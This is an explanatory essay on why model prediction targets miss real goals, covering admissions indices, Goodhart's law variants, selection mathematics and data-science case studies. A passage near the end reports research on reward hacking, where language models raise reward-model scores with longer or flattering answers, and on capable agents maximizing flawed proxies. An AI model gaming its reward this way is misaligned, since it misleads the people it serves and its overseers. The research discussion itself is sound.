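# Why Prediction Targets Miss Real Goals: Vague Aims, Conflicting Interests and Multiple Objectives

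## Targets, constructs and goals

Banks, hospitals, courts, employers and universities use predictive models to help decide what happens to people. A developer builds such a model from records of past cases, each containing facts known at the time, such as a test score, and a later outcome, such as a grade or a repaid loan. A learning algorithm finds the formula that best predicts the outcome from the facts, and the institution applies that formula to new people whose outcomes are still unknown. The recorded outcome that the model predicts is its *target variable*, or target.

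A model's target usually differs somewhat from what its users want to know. Judges want to know who will commit a crime if released, but the models they consult predict arrests. A health system may want to find its sickest patients, but its model predicts their bills. Even accurate predictions of arrests or bills can lead to bad decisions, because they are imperfect measures of crime and illness.

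The *goal* is the result that the decision should bring about, such as safer streets or better health. The *construct* is the quality or outcome that the target stands in for, such as health need or job performance, and often nobody can observe it directly. The target is therefore usually a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. Any systematic difference between the target and the construct is a *target-construct mismatch*. The *developer* is whoever chooses the target, which may be the firm that sells the model or the institution that uses it.

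### From a good class to an admission letter

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical college that trains a model on its past students to predict each applicant's grade-point average (GPA) at the end of the first year, then admits applicants with high predictions. American law schools have something similar. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), calculates for each participating school how well LSAT scores and undergraduate GPA predict first-year law grades.

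The college wants to admit a good class. Admissions officers want students with diverse interests who will contribute to the wider community, according to the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, and they may also weigh leadership, athletic ability, unusual life experience and need. To turn this goal into a prediction task, the college has to choose a narrower target, such as academic promise. That target leaves out the nonacademic considerations. It also leaves out the makeup of the class as a whole, because academic promise is judged separately for each applicant. A college that simply picks the most promising applicants could admit several hundred future economists and no one who wants to study classics.

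The college's database records first-year GPA but not academic promise. Geiser and Santelices (2007) call freshman grades the outcome that studies of admissions criteria use most often. First-year GPA leaves out whatever a student does after the first year. It also doesn't account for course difficulty, so ranking applicants by predicted GPA would favour people who take easy classes, as the textbook chapter notes.

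The meaning of a grade can change from one cohort to the next. Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, reports that 30 percent of students in Harvard's philosophy courses got A's in 2015-16 and 66 percent did last year. From fall 2027, Harvard will cap the number of A grades in most undergraduate courses at 20 percent of the students plus four, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026). A model trained on grades from before the cap would be predicting grades as they were awarded under the old rules.

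The model then produces a score by, in effect, looking up how past students with similar applications did and returning something like their average. For law schools the score is an index, a single number per applicant, which LSAC puts on the same scale as the school's own grades. The index leaves out whatever made a particular student do better or worse than others with the same test score and GPA, and those differences are large. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together in a straight line, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026) reports that in the latest year it covers, the test score and undergraduate GPA together had a correlation of 0.50 with first-year grades, averaged over 154 schools. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation in grades that the formula accounts for, about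 a quarter.

The 0.50 correlation is based only on enrolled students, because nobody else has first-year grades. Their scores vary less than those of applicants, which lowers the correlation. LSAC corrects for this and estimates 0.66 for the full applicant pool. The correction is reasonable, but the result is still an estimate that covers people who have no law school grades. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in lending, where a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

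The last step turns scores into decisions. The simplest rule is to admit everyone whose score exceeds a threshold *t*, set so that the class fills up. This rule does not account for the uncertainty in each score. An applicant with a predicted GPA of 3.31 can be admitted while one with 3.29 is rejected, even though the formula is not precise enough to distinguish them. The score also predicts only grades, not how much each applicant would gain from attending.

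Institutions can reduce the effect of this step. LSAC tells applicants that some law schools do not use an index at all and that the others use it in different ways. An admissions officer who reads the essays and references alongside the index can consider some of what the college left out at the start, which is impossible if the threshold alone decides.

### What counts as predictive optimization

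Wang and colleagues coined the term *predictive optimization* for systems that meet three conditions: they use machine learning, they predict future outcomes, and somebody uses those predictions to make decisions about individuals. The name refers to the developer optimizing the accuracy of the prediction.

They mark out the category with four imaginary admissions procedures:

- The college admits anyone with a test score above a cutoff and at least one extracurricular activity. This is a hand-written rule, with no machine learning in it.
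- A model learns from the past decisions of admissions officers and imitates them. It uses machine learning but does not predict a future event.
- A model ranks high schools by how well their graduates will do in college, and the college admits students from the top schools. The predictions concern schools, so the decisions are not about individuals.
- A model predicts each applicant's first-year GPA. Only this one is predictive optimization.

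The definition's boundaries are unclear, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A model can be so simple that it resembles a hand-written rule, and the law school index, with its two inputs, comes close. A human may also treat the score as one consideration among several. The definition excludes software that predicts where crime will happen, because the police then make decisions about places rather than people. But the gap between target and goal exists there too, since recorded crime is an imperfect measure of crime whether the police use it to rank people or streets.

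The table below gives five of the eight deployed systems that Wang and colleagues examined.

| System | Construct | Target | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | Risk if released before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release or bail amount |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement, or multiple referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
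| Navigate | Dropping out | Varies by school, e.g. enrolment until next fall or graduation within four years | Whether to offer a student help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health-care costs | Whether to enrol a patient in a high-risk programme |

Schools that use the same product, Navigate, to prevent the same thing can be predicting different outcomes. It is better to distinguish a construct from the decision-maker's goal, although the web page that accompanies the paper treats the two terms as synonyms. A college could measure academic promise perfectly and still not want to choose a class on promise alone.

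Predictive optimization changes what officials argue about. When they write rules by hand, they argue about which criteria should count and by how much. One drawback is that the criteria can reflect several aims that nobody has named. The textbook chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that American housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens, although helping those households seems closer to the purpose of housing assistance. The authorities rarely gave explicit reasons.

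A model trained to imitate past decisions repeats the decision-makers' practices, including their prejudices, more consistently than they did. It also cannot learn to detect signs they missed. If a medical scan contains an early sign of disease that no doctor recognises, doctors will have labelled the scan healthy, and a model trained on their labels will do the same. A model trained on what later happened to the patient could pick up the sign.

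This is an advantage of predicting outcomes. Another is that outsiders can inspect and dispute an explicit target. The drawback is that developers have to fit every aim into the choice of target, because after that each criterion is weighted by how much it improves accuracy. Wang and colleagues go further and consider all such systems illegitimate until their developers justify them. Target-construct mismatch is one of their seven objections.

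### Four reasons for a mismatch

The most familiar reason is that nobody can measure the construct. Offending is one example, since many crimes never come to light, and job performance is another. Wang and colleagues list what hiring models predict in its place: sales for a sales representative, a year's retention for a flight attendant, and average client ratings for a tutor. None of these covers whether the person helps colleagues, and student ratings of teachers are notoriously biased. Liu and colleagues distinguish constructs that are unobservable in principle, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that go unmeasured because measuring them is expensive or awkward, such as health need, which a hospital with enough money could assess in detail.

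Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, show what is at stake with a simple case, a person's height. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error:

measurement = true height + error

If the errors average out to zero, averaging many measurements gets as close to the true height as anyone likes. But suppose the heights come from dating websites, where both men and women exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles does not help, because these errors don't average out to zero. Proxies for social constructs often have similar errors, which are skewed in one direction and more so for some groups. Social scientists have dealt with such errors for a long time, but mostly when describing populations. Predictive optimization applies the proxy to one person at a time, so the error affects that person.

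Wang and colleagues give three further reasons why a prediction target can miss the real goal. The developer's aims may differ from society's. For example, the police may want to maximize speeding tickets while the public wants safer roads. The developer may also never have defined the aim concretely, as can happen when the aim is "performance". Finally, the aim may have too many parts for a single target to capture, as in holistic college admissions, where officers weigh many criteria.

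These three are problems with the goal, and better measurement would not solve them. A perfect measure of criminal behaviour would solve the problem with arrests, but a police department can already count speeding tickets exactly, and an exact count does not make the roads safer. The ticket example is not a target-construct mismatch under the paper's definition, in which the construct is whatever the developer intends to predict. If a department wants tickets and predicts tickets, its target matches its construct, but what the department wants still differs from what the public wants.

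Jacobs and Wallach similarly distinguish disputes over how to measure an agreed idea, which concern the assumptions behind the measurement, from disputes over what the idea should be, which concern values. They want people to argue about values openly rather than through the choice of a formula. They do not claim that measurement is free of values, and a vague aim is hard to place in either category because nobody can design a measure of "performance" before deciding what should count as performing well. If the target measures the goal badly, the developer needs better data, but better data will not resolve the disagreement if people object to the goal itself or cannot agree on it.

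Vague aims, conflicting interests and multiple objectives can all occur in the same system. A police department told to "improve traffic enforcement" has an unclear instruction, several things it might improve, and possibly its own interest in how many tickets it issues.

### Why accuracy does not measure the gap

Developers test a model by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes that they kept out of the training data, so the test doesn't measure how well the predictions match the construct. Suppose two students are equally promising, but one takes hard physics courses and gets a 3.2 GPA while the other takes easy courses and gets a 3.8. A model that predicts both GPAs exactly makes no error on this test, but it ranks the second student well above the first only because they took different courses.

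A model that predicts grades perfectly measures promise exactly as well as grades do. Grades may track promise very well or hardly at all, and we can't learn which from the model's accuracy.

The link between score and promise is even less certain when the model is imperfect. If the correlation between score and grades is *a* and the correlation between grades and promise is *b*, the correlation between score and promise can lie anywhere between *ab* − √((1−*a*²)(1−*b*²)) and *ab* + √((1−*a*²)(1−*b*²)). With LSAC's 0.66 for *a* and an invented 0.5 for *b*, the range is −0.32 to 0.98. The correlation would be 0.33 if the score were related to promise only through grades, but an accuracy test can't show whether that is so. These figures also describe the records before anyone acted on the scores. Selecting people on a proxy tends to weaken its link with the goal, an effect known as Goodhart's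 law.

The data scientists in *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) judged validity, meaning whether a model assesses the concept they had in mind, separately from predictive performance. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) warn that a model whose predictions closely match the records may still be estimating something other than what the decision requires. Liu and colleagues conclude that high accuracy alone rarely meets the real objectives of a deployed system. Their group includes all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, so their conclusion is not independent of that paper.

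Measuring the gap between the target and the construct requires a second measure of the construct, separate from the target. If first-year grades are the target for academic promise, the second measure might be later grades adjusted for course difficulty, or the judgment of teachers who know the students' work. These measures are also proxies, but their errors differ from those in first-year grades, so a disagreement can reveal a fault that testing against first-year grades could not.

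## What selecting on a proxy does to the goal

By the 1970s, economists and social scientists had noticed that an indicator can become less useful once somebody relies on it. The best-known statement of this idea comes from Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England. His paper *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) describes how the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit in 1971 and then had trouble operating it. When he first presented the paper, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he suggested that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it to control events. He has called this a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

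A teaching dialogue from Lancaster University gives the example of a government that restricts the sale of wedding rings to slow population growth. The policy would achieve little, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion independently. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. He wrote in 1976 that achievement tests can be good indicators under ordinary teaching, but that once scores become the goal of teaching, they lose this value and damage the teaching.

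The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was writing about examination performance, according to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*. "Target" here means a level that people try to reach, not the target variable of a model.

Goodhart's remark is about a relation between two quantities, which can break down without any cheating. Campbell's law is about people corrupting an indicator and the harm to the underlying process. Strathern's sentence is the most sweeping, since it drops Goodhart's "tend to". Taken literally, it is too strong, because selecting on a measure often weakens it without making it useless.

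### Before and after anyone acts

Part of the gap between a target and a goal exists before anyone uses the target. For example, first-year GPA doesn't account for course difficulty, whether or not a college uses it to choose students. Using the target can then widen the gap. This widening is called the *Goodhart effect*.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a college that selects students by their grades. Even if no pupil changes their behavior, the college may end up with students who take easy classes and care more about grades than about learning. If pupils then find out how the college chooses and switch to easier classes, grades become a worse guide to every pupil.

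A college can look for the original gap in its old records and choose a better target, but it can't learn from those records how pupils will respond to a later rule.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these effects into four kinds, which often occur together. A hypothetical college can illustrate how they differ. It gives scholarships to the students its model rates most likely to graduate, and the model relies heavily on how often students log in to the course website.

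A *regressional* effect arises because a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high values of the proxy also selects for high noise. Some students logged in a lot this month for reasons unrelated to their commitment. The students with the most logins will therefore be more committed than average, but their commitment will be less exceptional than their login counts. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact proxy.

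An *extremal* effect arises when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the relation between proxy and goal was observed. If the model learned from students who log in between two and twenty times a week, a student with two hundred logins may just have a bad connection. The formula may be too simple for the extremes, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve, or conditions there may be different. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit.

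In a *causal* effect, the institution's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Suppose the college makes daily logins compulsory. Logins go up, but nobody becomes more likely to graduate, and the college can no longer use logins to tell committed students from the rest.

An *adversarial* effect comes from other people with their own aims. For example, a student who wants the scholarship can write a script that logs in every hour.

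Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal and adversarial effects require somebody to change something, so a college cannot rule them out by studying students who had no reason to care about logins.

### Gaming by the people who are scored

People who know how an institution scores them will often try to raise their scores. This can serve the institution's goal, since an applicant who studies harder because grades count may learn more. It becomes a problem when there is an easier way to raise the proxy that does nothing for the goal, as when police officers meet a ticket quota without making any road safer.

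Gaming can also set back the goal. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so bases part of the grade on the number of questions asked. Students then ask questions that take up time and hinder learning. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the number of cobras grew.

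Institutions can make gaming harder by keeping the formula secret, adding randomness, combining several measures, or choosing the measure after people have acted. Manheim recommends that, before adopting a measure, designers imagine how they would game it. Each defence has drawbacks. Secrecy, for example, makes people trust a system less, and the law may require the institution to disclose how it decides.

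A deployed model can change its own data even if nobody tries to manipulate it. Researchers call this *performativity*. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the standard example of a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its users like. The next version of the model then learns from users whose tastes the previous version helped shape.

### What selection costs when nobody reacts

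The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Put the target and the goal on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1. Assume that they are *jointly normal*, which means that each follows a bell curve and that they are related by a straight line with even scatter around it. If their correlation is *r*, then

goal = *r* × target + √(1 − *r*²) × noise

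where the noise has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no relation to the target. Suppose the college picks everyone whose target exceeds a cutoff *t*. The noise still averages 0 among these people, because the college chose them on the target alone. So

average goal of the chosen = *r* × average target of the chosen

For a bell curve, the average of everyone above *t* is the curve's height at *t* divided by the share of people above *t*. To choose the top 3 percent, the college sets *t* at 1.88, where the curve's height is 0.068. The people chosen therefore average 0.068 / 0.03 = 2.27 on the proxy, and their average goal value is 2.27*r*.

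| Correlation *r* | Average goal of the chosen | Share of the chosen who are in the top 3% on the goal | Correlation among the chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.27 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.04 | about 60% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | about 20% | 0.20 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the college loses a tenth of the possible benefit, and with 0.5 it loses half. At 0.5, picking the top 3 percent achieves no more than picking the top 31 percent would with a perfect measure. This result is still much better than a lottery's average of 0.

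The last column shows why a measure looks worse after an institution has selected on it. The chosen people all score high on it, so the remaining differences between them are mostly noise.

In practice a college selects on a predicted target, and *r* is then the correlation between the score and the goal. If the index has a correlation of 0.66 with first-year grades across the whole applicant pool, as LSAC estimates, the top 3 percent by index would get grades about 1.5 standard deviations above the average applicant's. If its correlation with academic promise is 0.33, as in the earlier invented example, the same group would be only 0.75 standard deviations above average in promise.

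*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same kind of relation for picking whichever of several candidate changes to an AI system scores highest. It equates the result with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will show. Breeders expect the offspring to be less exceptional than the parents but still find selection worthwhile.

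### Errors that differ between groups

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have the same distribution of the goal, with a correlation of 0.9 in each, but the records understate the target by half a standard deviation for everyone in group B. This is *label bias*, an error in the recorded target that differs systematically between groups.

A single cutoff that admits 3 percent of all applicants now admits 4.6 percent of group A and 1.4 percent of group B, so group A gets about 76 percent of the places. If the college admitted half the applicants, group A would get only 60 percent. The same bias skews admissions more when the college is more selective, because a bell curve thins out quickly towards the top.

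The average goal value of the admitted class falls only from 2.04 to 1.99. A college that monitored only the quality of its classes would hardly notice the change. It might notice that its students from group B are better on average than those from group A (2.29 against 1.89), because they had to meet a higher standard to get in.

Groups can also differ in how noisy their measurements are. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes an extreme case in which ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in five hundred auctions. Similarly, suppose errors average zero in both groups, but the correlation between measurement and true value is 0.9 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Ranking everyone on the raw measurement then gives about 96 percent of the places to group B because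 its measurements are more spread out, even though its members are no better.

A model that estimates each person's goal value separately by group does the reverse. It pulls group B's unreliable measurements towards the average, so about 96 percent of the places go to group A. The admitted class is much better, averaging 1.79 rather than 1.07, but group B gets very few places even though it is just as good. The college can only fix this by measuring group B more accurately.

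### Why very large errors matter

The calculations so far assume bell-curve errors, which have a *light tail*, meaning that enormous errors almost never occur. A *heavy tail* falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large errors are rare but do occur. A GPA can't exceed 4.0, which limits how far luck can raise it, but a salesperson's yearly revenue has no maximum, and a single huge order can dominate it.

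Suppose an employer finds a salesperson with ten times the usual sales. If luck has a light tail, this probably took great skill as well as luck. If luck has a heavy tail and skill does not, one freak order explains the sales better than extraordinary skill does, and the salesperson may be average. Searching for even higher sales would then only turn up bigger freak orders.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study selection on a proxy that equals the goal plus an error unrelated to the goal. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top cases shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. They also study a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an error that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. In that case, the average goal value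 of the selected cases first rises with stricter selection, then falls back to the average of the whole population. They call the Goodhart effect *weak* when the correlation among the top cases is near zero and *strong* when it is negative.

For heavy-tailed errors they suggest selecting at least a share √(1/*r*² − 1) of the candidates. With a correlation *r* of 0.9, the minimum is about half of all candidates, and even with 0.99 it is 14 percent. Yet in the bell-curve case, an employer could select the top 3 percent with a correlation of 0.9 and lose very little. An employer therefore can't work out how selective to be from the correlation alone. The rule is only a rough guide, because in another of their examples, where the goal also has a heavy tail, the strong effect appears only at a selection rate of about one in four million.

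Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general versions, again for errors unrelated to the goal. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is much lighter, the average goal value ends up no better than with no selection as selection gets harder. If the error's tail falls off faster than an exponential and the goal has no upper limit, harder selection raises the average goal value without limit.

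Selecting candidates above a cutoff never does worse than picking at random if the error is unrelated to the goal, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to clear the cutoff. It can do worse only when the error depends on the goal. For example, if weak salespeople gamble on long shots while good ones work steadily, the highest sales figures could belong to weak salespeople who got lucky. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that if errors vary most among sufficiently poor candidates, selecting above an extreme cutoff does worse than picking at random, even when the errors follow a bell curve.

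*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also allows the error to depend on the goal, and it redefines the terms by what happens to the goal. The effect is *benign* if the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum, *weak* if the goal stays below its maximum, and *strong* if the goal falls to its minimum. A return to the population average is therefore weak under these definitions, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law example counts as strong under the older one.

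| Error | Other assumptions | Average goal as selection gets harder | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bell curve | Error unrelated to the goal; goal has no upper limit | Rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Bell curve | Error may depend on the goal; goal also follows a bell curve and varies more than the error | Rises without limit (benign) | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Exponential tail | Error unrelated to the goal; goal has a maximum | Levels off below the maximum | Gui and colleagues |
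| Heavy tail | Error unrelated to the goal; goal has a much lighter tail | Returns to the population average | Kwa and colleagues |
| Bell curve, widest for poor candidates | Goal has a minimum and a maximum | Ends below the population average | Gui and colleagues |
| Heavy tail, larger when the goal is low | One specific pair of distributions | Falls to its minimum (strong) | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

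All six results describe the limit as selection becomes ever stricter. A college that admits 3 percent of its applicants is far from that limit, but an automated search can get much closer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated choosing a recommendation algorithm from 100,000 candidates, using a test that underestimated how much users' tastes would drift towards what they had already seen. Test scores and real performance had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the candidate with the highest test score had a real score of 986, while the highest real score among the candidates was 56,539.

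Much of this mathematics comes from research on AI training, where the same problem occurs. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to get high scores from it. The score combines truthfulness, tone and safety into one number, and a language model can raise it with longer or more flattering answers, as Wang, Tian and colleagues describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Maier and colleagues think strong Goodhart effects are plausibly the default under intense optimization, since nobody can describe the errors in advance. The measurements so far are more reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found the scores of the reward models they tested look mostly light-tailed, although the errors are probably not independent of quality. When Gui and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers, picking from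 more answers rarely made the result worse, and did so only in code generation.

### How much a proxy has to capture

A proxy that works for a weak optimizer can fail for a powerful one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about its designer's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable AI agent can safely maximize it. Their agent knows its environment completely and always finds the action with the highest expected proxy score. They prove that

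information needed ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any one outcome. *D* measures how far a safe result is from the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective. In a complex world *p* is tiny, because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. The proxy then has to cover a huge number of acceptable outcomes in case most of them prove unattainable.

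The proof assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to what is attainable, and that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. The second assumption is unrealistic because people usually value similar outcomes similarly. A second theorem relaxes it, but only for outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help. However little information the designer can supply, the agent can do better by pursuing some proxy up to some limit than by acting without any information. This requires that some of the best uninformed actions turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right limit. An admissions office is in a much safer position than this agent, because it can only choose among the people who apply.

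Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, looks for conditions under which maximizing a proxy does harm. In Neth's model resources are limited and the proxy leaves out some features that matter, and a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows that maximizing the proxy drives the omitted features to their lowest possible level. Neth adds two conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in the best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best state.
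- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then does worse than leaving things alone.

In Neth's example of the difference, the true value is happiness plus beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy takes happiness to about 4.25 and beauty to 0. If both start at 3, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, the total rises from 4 to about 4.25, although the best possible total is about 6.6. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but Actual Balance holds only in the first.

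Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a different condition, Compactness. Neth objects that it guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and that it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's own conditions are also limited, because the main model includes no uncertainty and nobody who games the proxy, and the results hold only in the long run.

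### When a proxy is safe to use

Every measure is imperfect, but many work well. A college that rejected all imperfect measures would have to admit students by lottery or by an admissions officer's impressions, which are also a proxy for promise. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses proxy optimization as a source of catastrophic risk, accepts that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimization does not always make things worse. It recommends validating a proxy under the selection and interventions it will guide.

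When a score is used just to select people, choosing a smaller share can lower the average goal value only if, somewhere in the ranking, people with higher scores do worse on the goal than people with lower scores. Gui and colleagues prove the equivalent for picking the highest-scoring of several candidates. An institution can check for such a reversal by sorting past cases into bands by score and comparing the bands on a separate measure of the goal. If the top band is no better than the one below it, a stricter cutoff will not help.

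The test has to focus on the top of the ranking. When a system picks the best of 64 candidates, about half of its picks come from the top 1 percent of scores, so a fault there can spoil the results while barely affecting overall accuracy. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the scores ranked pairs of candidates correctly about 83 percent of the time, yet choosing from a larger pool still made the result worse. Data on the top of the ranking are also scarce. Three percent of a thousand applicants is thirty people, which is too few to detect a small decline, and their results are of little use for predicting the effect of a stricter cutoff.

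A proxy is reasonably safe if it passes this test at the intended cutoff, its errors do not systematically favour one group, and the people it ranks can't easily raise their scores without also advancing the goal. Past data can support the first two conditions but not the third, because people may not have tried to game the proxy yet.

Somebody therefore has to keep measuring the goal after the system goes into use. Neth suggests optimizing a proxy until the true goal starts to fall, then stopping and looking for a better proxy. This only requires knowing whether the goal is getting better or worse, not by how much. But it works slowly when the goal takes years to observe. A college that judges its admissions rule by how many students complete a four-year degree will have admitted at least three more classes under that rule before the first one graduates.

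## How a vague aim becomes a target

Many projects begin before anyone has said what the goal is, so the institution can't check a target against it. For example, a manager asks for better sales leads, or a hospital wants to find patients who need more help. A data scientist then has to turn the request into a prediction task with a definite target, population and data set, a process called *problem formulation*.

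Practical guides usually place the choice of a target at the start of a project, when managers explain what they want and analysts translate it into a technical question. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows a project in which the translation kept changing until the company gave up.

### From "lead quality" to a credit score

Passi and Barocas studied a business they call CarCorp, which was owned by a large American internet company. In 2017 one of them spent six months at the parent company as a data scientist, interviewing colleagues and taking notes. CarCorp collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

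People at CarCorp disagreed about what made a sales lead good. Some looked at the potential buyer's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they settled on judging leads by whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Because dealers had different rules for approving loans, the task became matching each buyer with the dealer most likely to approve a loan, and the target would be the dealers' decisions.

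CarCorp had handled close to two million leads that year, but dealers had little reason to tell it which ones they had approved, and few did. The data scientists asked the business to start collecting approvals. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could use right away. Credit scores matter a great deal to lenders, and CarCorp had approximate scores, in ranges such as 476 to 525, for about 10 percent of its leads. Under American law, it could not get exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. The new plan was to predict the range for the other 90 percent.

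The ranges came from several suppliers and overlapped, so a data scientist began reconciling them. The business analysts then said that, according to market research and word of mouth, a score above 500 made approval much more likely. The data scientist could therefore sort most of the ranges into just two classes, above and below 500, and a good lead was now defined as a person with a score above 500.

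The model did not work. Many leads fell in the 476–525 range, which includes people on both sides of the line, and the best attempts to separate them did little better than chance. Free data on local incomes and house prices did not help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't find out whether it would help without buying it first. Two months later CarCorp stopped the project.

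The staff had replaced quality with the ability to get a loan, that ability with dealers' decisions, and those decisions with credit scores. Each of the three substitutions was sensible, but their errors accumulate. If each substitute had a correlation of 0.8 with the thing it replaced, and each step added only unrelated error, credit scores would have a correlation of about 0.5 with quality.

The substitutions also changed who would benefit. With matching, someone with a score of 480 could still reach a dealer who had approved similar people before, whereas the cutoff would hide that person from every dealer. But matching would also repeat dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices, while the cutoff might send them some people they had previously overlooked. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which version is fairer. The staff never debated this, and their choice depended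 much more on what data they had, what more would cost and how easily they could label it.

Passi and Barocas describe a single project, which they chose because its problem formulation was so visible, although they saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company. The model never went into use, so its effects on borrowers are hypothetical.

### How predictability displaces validity

The fifteen data scientists interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage*, eight in education and seven in health care, described the same kind of improvisation. They typically started from an outcome already in their records, looked at how it performed and then adjusted it. They wanted the target to be valid, but also predictable by a model, simple to explain and maintain, recorded by other schools or clinics, and inexpensive to collect.

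These wishes conflict. One interviewee built a model of student "engagement" from several outcomes. When it showed that a new product feature had not increased engagement, the engineers questioned the model, and the interviewee went back to a single outcome regarded as hard data. Another interviewee, who worked on a mathematics tutoring platform, wanted to know how well pupils could read without taking up lesson time with more tests. The team estimated this from their performance in an early lesson, after checking that measure against reading tests from the few schools that had them.

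Some interviewees combined outcomes to get closer to the construct. One data scientist wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students. They predicted students' grades from their test scores and treated lower grades than predicted as a sign of poor work ethic. Students who scored poorly on this measure were more willing to copy homework, which is some evidence that it works. But illness or a paid job can also make grades lower than predicted. Combining outcomes also requires deciding how much weight to give each one.

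Others swapped one target for another. One researcher modelling complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function. The new target was closely related to the biomarkers the model used as inputs, so the model's success may have been partly circular. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a prediction method, not to treat patients.

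Switching to a more predictable target is sometimes justified, since even a perfectly valid target is useless if nothing predicts it. Suppose the first target has a correlation of 0.9 with the construct, but the model's score has a correlation of only 0.3 with the target. If the score is related to the construct only through the target, its correlation with the construct is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Suppose the score for a second target has a correlation of 0.8 with that target. If the second target has a correlation of 0.5 with the construct, switching raises the score's correlation with the construct to 0.40. If the second target's correlation with the construct is only 0.2, switching lowers it to 0.16. Measured accuracy rises from 0.3 to 0.8 in both cases.

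Teams therefore see the gain in accuracy at once but may never notice the loss in validity. One interviewee decided whether to continue a project by checking whether the model reached 0.7 on a common accuracy measure. The measure is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Validity has no comparable number, and interviewees were more flexible about it. *Measurement as Bricolage* uses the term *standard erosion* for the gradual lowering of a standard as a team tries one target after another. Several of the projects showed signs of it.

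The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks and mostly described their own past work. Their fifteen accounts can show how validity is compromised, but not how often this happens.

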